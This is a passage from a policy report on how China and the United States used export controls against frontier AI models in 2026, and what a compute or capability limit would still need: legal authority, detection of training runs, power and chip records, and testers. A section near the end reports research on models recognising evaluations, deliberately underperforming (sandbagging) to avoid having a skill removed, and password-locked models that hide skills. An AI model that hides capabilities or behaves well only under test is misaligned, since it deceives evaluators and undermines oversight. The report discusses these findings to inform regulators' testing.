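Nobody yet knows how an automatic licence would work for technology. A MOFCOM spokesperson implied that a company could report an export and go ahead immediately, and *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, describes the procedure as "immediate approval upon filing". China already issues automatic licences for trade in some goods, and Colville notes that these usually take ten working days. He expects the ministries to monitor open-weight releases and seldom obstruct them, but says they could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release.

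The licence for publishing weights would at first be only a filing in practice, but officials could turn it into a real permit by taking longer to approve it. The FDA did much the same when it declared drug applications incomplete. For now, the draft may even speed up releases, because technology already in the public domain is exempt, so a company can avoid the controls by publishing before the final catalogue takes effect.

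The Hangzhou company could also train a model ten times larger and use it in-house without dealing with MOFCOM. If it offered the model to the Chinese public, it would have to file it with the CAC but still would not need an export licence.

### Why Chinese developers cut back hacking skills

Within a month of the announcement, several leading Chinese companies had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at attacking systems and better at defending them. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

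The draft probably explains part of this. A company could not export a model that counts as prohibited attack technology at all, so one that wants foreign users has reason to keep its models well outside the definition. It also has reason to act early, because a large model takes months to train and nobody knows when the final catalogue will appear.

But the ban covers only technology that meets specified thresholds and could attack sensitive systems, and companies could have waited for the final text. They also had other motives. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Z.ai's security review of GLM-5.3 came two months before the draft. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said publicly that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.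 Alibaba can also earn more from a model that customers have to pay to use.

If the draft contributed, it affected what companies built before officials had refused any licence, which would support the argument that developers plan for the tests they expect. Such pressure would not make every model safe, however. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method eliminates all of a model's risk.

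### Days to block, longer to decide

The June letter is strong evidence that a government can redirect an existing tool within days. Lutnick blocked two models three days after their release, using an eight-year-old statute and a type of letter that BIS already used for chips. MOFCOM's registration system took effect on the day the ministry announced it. If either government had needed a new law first, it could hardly have acted before 2027.

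The June case was unusually easy in some respects, though. Anthropic is an American company that was preparing to go public, and it ran the models on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights, the letter would have come three days too late to contain them. Forrest likewise warns that action after a release won't always work, particularly for open-source models. Anthropic also chose to comply with an order of doubtful legality, while another company might have asked a court to suspend it the same night.

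The other measures took much longer to prepare. MOFCOM began talks with companies around June and published the draft in October, but the ministries had still not adopted the licences in early December. The National Law Review called the rule on rented computing "long-awaited". BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

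Even in June, deciding what to do took longer than blocking the models. The letter set no standard for Fable 5 to meet, and the classified benchmark that might have supplied one did not yet exist, so officials and Anthropic's engineers spent 18 days working out what would be acceptable. Anthropic warned that if the government blocked every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release anything new. A government can improvise like this to restrict one model for a few weeks, but it would find it much harder to restrict a dozen companies' models for years.

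### Why both governments used export controls

Neither government used the rules that most people have in mind when they propose building on existing AI regulation. SB 53 had been in force for five months when Commerce sent its letter, and it gave nobody the power to stop Fable 5. In China the CAC already had a procedure for testing models, but MOFCOM wrote the first rules to single out frontier models by size. That summer, ChinaTalk's contributors imagined three ways Beijing might restrict a Chinese model as capable as Mythos, two of which put the CAC in charge.

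Export-control law suited both governments because it already lets officials refuse permission. They can require a licence from one company without first defining a dangerous model for the whole industry, and they can cite national security, which makes secrecy easier to defend. The governments' choice supports the conclusion from older regulatory systems that the power to object matters more than collecting information. It also weakens the case for extending the CAC's filing requirement and the state laws, since officials in a hurry used export controls instead.

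The older AI rules still had some influence. Citing international practice, MOFCOM used a threshold of 10^26 operations that came from American law, and the number now has the same meaning in Sacramento and Beijing. That could save time if Washington and Beijing ever negotiated a shared compute limit. The CAC would still be the obvious agency to act if Beijing thought a model too dangerous for people in China, because MOFCOM's draft doesn't cover domestic use.

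Export controls have a basic weakness as limits, because they restrict who receives a technology but not who makes it. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A company that had verified its users' nationality could have kept its American customers and let its American staff continue working with the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need such checks. If companies add them, another identical letter would not affect most American use.

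### Access and state advantage

Both governments may have wanted to control who gets powerful models without slowing their development. If so, the 2026 measures show how states protect an advantage, and they give little reason to hope for a limit on frontier AI.

Much of the evidence fits this view. Executive Order 14409 gives federal agencies access to the most capable models before almost anyone else. Three days after the order was signed, Forrest reports, the White House issued a memorandum that commits the government to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence, and his department restored access to Mythos 5 to American organisations first. At MOFCOM's summer meetings, officials discussed how to punish leaks of AI technology and who should be allowed to invest in Chinese start-ups. According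 to the same report, they were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. ChinaTalk describes the export catalogue as a list of technologies that give Beijing leverage over other countries. Hogue-Spears's remark that there is little evidence of a halt in Chinese policy also fits this view.

ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about how Beijing would handle a Chinese model on a par with Mythos. In one scenario, Beijing would let the model be released with minimal intervention. In another, ministries and state companies would get it first, then trusted private firms, and finally consumers in a limited form. In the third, only the government and the laboratory that built the model would have access to it, and the public would hear only rumours.

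| ChinaTalk writer | Release with little intervention | Access in stages | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Jordan thought China's security services would not want to give everyone a hacking tool, and that this concern would outweigh the diffuse benefits of open models. Aqib had become more confident of a free release after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 without fuss. Irene pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons programme. These are guesses by four colleagues, made three months before Announcement 48, and they differ too much to be a useful forecast. But all three scenarios assume that the company finishes the model, and in two of them the state is among its first users. In the staged version, officials use their early access to repair Chinese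 systems and to look for ways into foreign ones.

MOFCOM's draft falls between the first two scenarios. It would require permission to export the weights of leading models but grant it automatically for open-weight releases.

Some evidence suggests a wider concern about safety. A MOFCOM spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and the prohibited abilities include self-replication and escape from a sandbox. Those abilities would be dangerous no matter who had the model, including its developer. But the draft bans only their export, so a Chinese laboratory could still build a model that copies itself if it did not export the model. This may reflect Beijing's priorities, or only MOFCOM's role as a trade ministry.

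The American rule on rented computing shows that a government is willing to slow a rival's AI development. If the rule delays Moonshot's next flagship model by six months, it will have done what a compute limit is supposed to do, but only to one side. BIS's licensing system could in principle help enforce a limit that both countries agreed on, since it requires data centres to find out which customers are renting large numbers of chips. Used only against China, it lengthens the American lead and gives Chinese companies a reason to move to chips that Washington doesn't control.

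## What a compute or capability limit still lacks

As of early December 2026, no AI rule in force in China or the United States lets an official stop a domestic company from training a larger model. The table below scores the CAC's filing, the US state laws and the two countries' export controls against the six requirements of a limit. The scores are judgements based on what each law allows and how officials used it in 2026. "Partly" means that officials could use what already exists but would have to extend it.

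| Requirement | China's filing | US state laws | US export controls | China's export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: authority to refuse | No | No | Partly: computing abroad for Chinese companies | No |
| Compute: defined trigger | No | Yes: 10^26 operations | Partly: capacity, not total operations | Partly: 10^26 operations, in draft |
| Compute: sight before training | No | No | Partly: customers of foreign data centres | No |
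| Compute: test | No | Partly: Illinois audits from 2028 | Partly: chip counts | No |
| Compute: staffed body | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Compute: deterrent sanction | Partly: can suspend a service | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability: authority to refuse | Partly: public launches | No | Partly: foreign access | Partly: exports, in draft |
| Capability: defined trigger | No | Partly: companies' own thresholds | No | Partly: attack tools, in draft |
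| Capability: sight before release | Yes | Partly: summaries of in-house risks | No | Partly: registration before export |
| Capability: test | Partly: tests content | Partly: companies' own tests | Partly: other agencies' tests | No |
| Capability: staffed body | Yes | Partly | Partly: no testers of its own | Partly: no testers of its own |
| Capability: deterrent sanction | Yes: loss of the Chinese market | No | Yes | Yes |

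The most basic gap is legal authority. The CAC's rules exempt companies that only develop a model, and the state laws only require companies to provide information. Export-control law applies when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. If a company trains a model in Texas and lets only its American staff use it, none of these laws lets officials refuse permission.

A compute limit already has a usable trigger, since three American states and MOFCOM's draft all use 10^26 operations. Nobody has an equivalent trigger for capabilities. In his June letter, Lutnick named two models but didn't say what level of ability was too high, and the CAC's published pass marks concern content. MOFCOM's draft sets performance thresholds for AI attack tools, but those would apply only to exports.

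BIS and MOFCOM employ officials who grant and refuse licences, while the state offices are still recruiting. Export controls also carry stronger penalties than the state laws. A wilful breach of American export law can lead to 20 years in prison, and a Chinese company that exports restricted technology without a licence risks prosecution. California's maximum fine for a violation is less than the $1.4 million it would cost to rent 30,000 H100s for one day, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

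### Ninety-six days of training

A compute limit works only if officials learn of a training run before it ends. An Nvidia H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

On 30,000 chips, the training run would take about 96 days, so a company that starts on 1 March finishes around 5 June. If it then spends three months refining and testing the model, a filing made at release reaches the regulator in September, too late for a compute limit to stop the training.

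Finding out partway through the run is only a little better. After 30 days, the company would already have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, more than training GPT-4 is thought to have taken. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training in case a machine fails, so the company would still have a capable model if officials ordered it to stop that day. Officials therefore need notice before the run starts, or within its first days.

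They could look for the cluster itself. Thirty thousand H100s fill 3,750 eight-chip servers, each drawing up to about 10 kilowatts, or 38 megawatts in total. In China's very large data centres, cooling and other equipment add an average of 34% to the power the servers use, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The cluster would need around 50 megawatts, enough for a small town. The company needs permission to connect that much power, a supplier for the chips, and either its own building or a landlord. Each of these leaves records, but officials who have nothing to do with AI policy hold most of them.

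### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the Texas utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's electricity grid, to stop connecting new data centres until they had completed an audit. Applicants had to report their financing, their power and water use, and their efforts to protect neighbours from noise and traffic. They also had to say who owned or controlled each project, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

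The commission had earlier surveyed 377 data-centre firms about water and power without threatening to refuse them a connection, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. The audit, which carried that threat, had more than 250 questions, and 95% of projects had answered by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The two surveys didn't cover exactly the same companies, but the threat clearly got more of them to reply. Texas used its existing power over the grid to get nearly complete answers from an industry in four months, without passing a new law.

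The answers would be of limited use for a compute limit. The categories in Abbott's order do not include the number or type of chips, the customers who would use them, or whether the site would train models. Texas could ask about these in another survey, but it would still need a way to decide which projects to examine closely. ERCOT's queue held requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them from data centres, and a 50-megawatt cluster is about 0.01% of the total.

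A company could also avoid the questions. The pause did not cover sites that generate their own power or those outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso. It applied only to new connections, so a company could fill an existing data centre with new chips.

Texas has some power over data centres that are already running. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. A cut could stop a training run, but the law allows one only when the grid is short of electricity. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would probably fall below the 75-megawatt threshold.

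Some of the difficulties were administrative. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. In October campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its electronic filing system and asked for applications on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed normal reviews in November. By then Abbott had lost the governorship to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws.

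ERCOT also asked developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers. Only six had said they were open to it by 3 December. Confidential records are enough for a regulator's own investigations, but they would not reassure a foreign government that wanted to check US compliance with an agreement.

### What Chinese officials can see

The planning commission, the NDRC, oversees both the National Energy Administration and the National Data Administration, so it is well placed to find large clusters. The energy administration counted 42 clusters of around 10,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and one built with weaker Chinese chips would take longer. Officials looking for a run of that size could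 start with those 42 clusters and any larger ones opened since, and could probably contact all the operators within a week.

The data administration has a platform that monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can schedule work on 110,000 petaflops of computing, about 7% of the national total at the end of 2025. The industry ministry announced in September 2026 that China had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The government built these systems to help customers find spare capacity, and neither announcement describes any check on what customers do with the chips. If a monitor shows only that 30,000 chips have been busy for three months, officials can't tell whether the chips are training one model or answering millions of users' questions.

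Inspectors could find out by visiting computing facilities. Shanghai's 2026 energy inspections cover those with more than 800 standard racks, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). Chinese statistics usually count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is about two megawatts. That is a small fraction of the power a 10^26 run on 30,000 H100s would need. The inspectors check energy efficiency, so they would need new instructions and some technical help to check a training run.

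Chinese agencies already cooperate to some extent. In 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the energy administration, the industry ministry and the data administration jointly issued the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy*. But Beijing's records would not help Washington unless Beijing shared them. ChinaTalk notes that satellites can find Chinese data centres but can't show which chips are inside or how heavily companies use them. It adds that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's total AI computing power.

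### Cloud customers and chip purchases

A company that rents out chips knows who uses them, how many, and for how long. Its records are probably the best evidence of a training run apart from the developer's own logs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training powerful models. That September it proposed that developers report every quarter on large computing clusters and on any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. It had not adopted either rule when President Biden left office.

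The September proposal would have provided the notice that a compute limit needs, and officials could reuse much of its text. But the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, most of which expires unless Congress renews it, so officials would first have to check that the Act still gave them the power.

The US government now collects more information about some chips abroad than about chips at home. According to the National Law Review, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of foreign data centres' customer checks, including who owns each customer, under November's rule on rented computing. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that American companies are exempt there if they meet reporting requirements. An American developer may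 therefore have to tell BIS about its chips in Malaysia but not about a larger cluster in Virginia. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

These records cover Chinese developers unevenly. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips overseas, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its chips, and BIS would learn little about a run on those systems.

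Beijing controls some chip purchases directly. In January 2026 Chinese officials told companies to stop buying Nvidia's H200, and then to buy it only when "necessary", which they did not define, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). By July they were preparing to let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy limited numbers. Companies had to say how many chips they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences.

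American licences reportedly allow each of those two companies up to 100,000 H200s (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Since an H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, one company's full allowance could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. But most of the chips must stay outside mainland China, where Beijing's import licences won't cover them, though American export records should. Neither covers smuggled chips. For Chinese-made chips, Beijing would have to get sales figures from Huawei and its competitors, which it could easily demand.

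### A threshold that weakens

A limit fixed at 10^26 operations would become less strict every year as developers learned to train models more efficiently. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, then after two years a company needs only a ninth as much computation to reach the same capability:

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

Training runs also become harder to detect at the same rate. A run that once took 96 days on 30,000 chips would take about 11 days on the same number of chips, or 96 days on 3,300. A cluster of 3,300 chips needs less than six megawatts, so officials watching only for very large grid connections would miss it.

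Estimates of the rate vary widely, from 3 to 60 times a year in Barnett's range. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or roughly 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Computation needed after two years | Chips needed for a 96-day run |
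|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9,300 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |

The last row is hard to believe. If it held for frontier capabilities in general, a student could soon train today's best model on a single server. Rates that high probably describe particular skills over short periods. Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gains they could explain depended on training at large scale, so small models had improved much more slowly.

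Even the moderate rate, a threefold efficiency gain each year, is a problem for a limit shared by Washington and Beijing. At that rate, a Chinese developer that never trained above 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the current Chinese maximum according to ChinaTalk, could match today's 10^26 models in about 18 months. The limit would restrict American companies first, and Chinese companies could catch up without breaking it.

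A government could lower the threshold every year to keep pace, but each reduction would bring smaller clusters, more companies and more university laboratories under the rule. Eventually, the government would have to rely more on testing what models can do.

### Who could test for dangerous capabilities

The obvious American candidate is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Like BIS, it belongs to the Commerce Department, so the same secretary oversees one agency that can test a model and another that can restrict its export. CAISI focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It tests American models through voluntary agreements with their developers and can test any model whose weights are public, but it can't demand access to an unreleased model. Its test of Kimi K3 with the UK's AISI suggests that a useful check of hacking ability takes days or weeks once the tasks are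 ready.

China also has testers, but most of the experience with dangerous capabilities is outside the CAC. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of then-recent models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception. It used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The models it tested are now well over a year old. The industry ministry's research institute, CAICT, also runs safety benchmarks. Beijing could build on this work if it wanted to add a hacking test to the filing.

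China's standards committee, TC260, is working on a way to sort AI applications by risk. A draft standard released on 15 July 2026 classifies them by where they are used, what task they perform, and how capable and autonomous they are. It then assigns one of five grades, from low to "extraordinarily major", based on the probability and severity of harm (China Briefing, 2026). The standard would be voluntary, but regulators often use such documents to judge whether a company complies with binding law. According to China Briefing, the grades could later support stricter filing or licensing.

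The draft grades applications, however, so it may not cover a model that a developer keeps in-house. It also gives little detail about who would perform an expensive test. China Briefing reports that outside firms charge about $2,000 to $11,000 to help with a generative AI filing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used far more than that in computing credits, and a capability limit would need work much closer to that investigation than to help with a filing.

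Better-funded tests would still leave doubt about what a model that passes can do. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails might still succeed for someone who gives it better tools, better instructions or more time. Biological capabilities are even harder to test. Testers cannot ethically ask a novice to make a dangerous pathogen, so they rely on exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks.

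Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked several models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

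Recognising a test doesn't always change the result. It matters most in tests of conduct, such as whether a model obeys its safety rules, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. To distort the result of a skill test, a model would have to perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) showed that this is possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models got more answers wrong on an arithmetic test when they were given documents saying that a high score would lead the developer to remove the skill. The researchers designed the experiment to provoke this, so it doesn't show how often sandbagging happens in real tests. But a capability limit would create a similar situation, because a high score would block the model.

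A developer could also train a model to hide a skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested a remedy in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They built models that performed a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the full skill without the password. Testers who can retrain a model can therefore make hiding a skill much harder. The CAC's testers normally have only user accounts, which don't allow retraining. Both Chinese and American capability tests would need access to the weights or to a tool for retraining them.

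Regulators would also have to decide what to do when a test result is unclear. Restricting the model by default, as American law now does with new chemicals, would give developers a reason to offer better access, but it could block many harmless models until the tests improved.

### How long each government would need

The times below are estimates as of early December 2026, based on how long similar steps have taken. No government has published a timetable of this kind. The estimates assume that leaders have already decided to act.

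| Time needed | China | US federal government | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Tell named companies to delay a release or stop a known run | Block foreign access to one model; ask companies to wait | Ask a court for an emergency order |
| 3 to 12 months | Add hacking tests to the filing; require notice of large runs | Require reports of planned runs and large clusters | Require notice of runs in New York; pass a stronger act in California |
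| 1 to 3 years, or longer | Create a training permit in law, with reliable tests | Pass a law that lets officials refuse a training run | Operate a release permit that has survived in court |

The estimate for Beijing in the first row is based on the H200 freeze and on the limits on children's gaming, which Beijing imposed with two days' notice. The main uncertainty is whether officials would know about the run. The estimate in the second row is based on TC260, which took less than five months to finalize its draft pass marks for chatbots. Requiring operators of large clusters to report long training runs should take about as long, because officials already know where many of the clusters are. A formal permit would take longer, because it needs at least a State Council regulation, and companies and ministries would argue over who runs it.

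Washington could send another letter like Lutnick's within days, but it would have the same doubtful legal basis and the same focus on foreigners. A reporting rule would probably take most of a year. Commerce took more than ten months after Biden's order to publish its September 2024 proposal, though it would now have a draft to work from. BIS can move faster when it skips the usual wait, as it did in November, but a rule for American companies at home would draw more lawsuits.

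The federal government would need an act of Congress to gain the power to refuse training runs, and Congress has not passed even a reporting law for frontier AI. An estimate of one to three years is therefore optimistic unless something frightens legislators, as thalidomide did in 1962.

New York's act takes effect in January 2027, so its new office could plausibly require notice of training runs by the end of that year. California's legislature took nine months to pass SB 53, and at that pace it could pass a version of the November recommendations by autumn 2027. Most California acts take effect the January after they pass. The states would need longer to find testers and defend a release permit in court than to write the law.

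A compute limit would also be weaker the longer it took to pass. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year and Congress adopted a limit of 10^26 operations in December 2028, the limit would allow models as capable as those that take 9 × 10^26 operations to train today.
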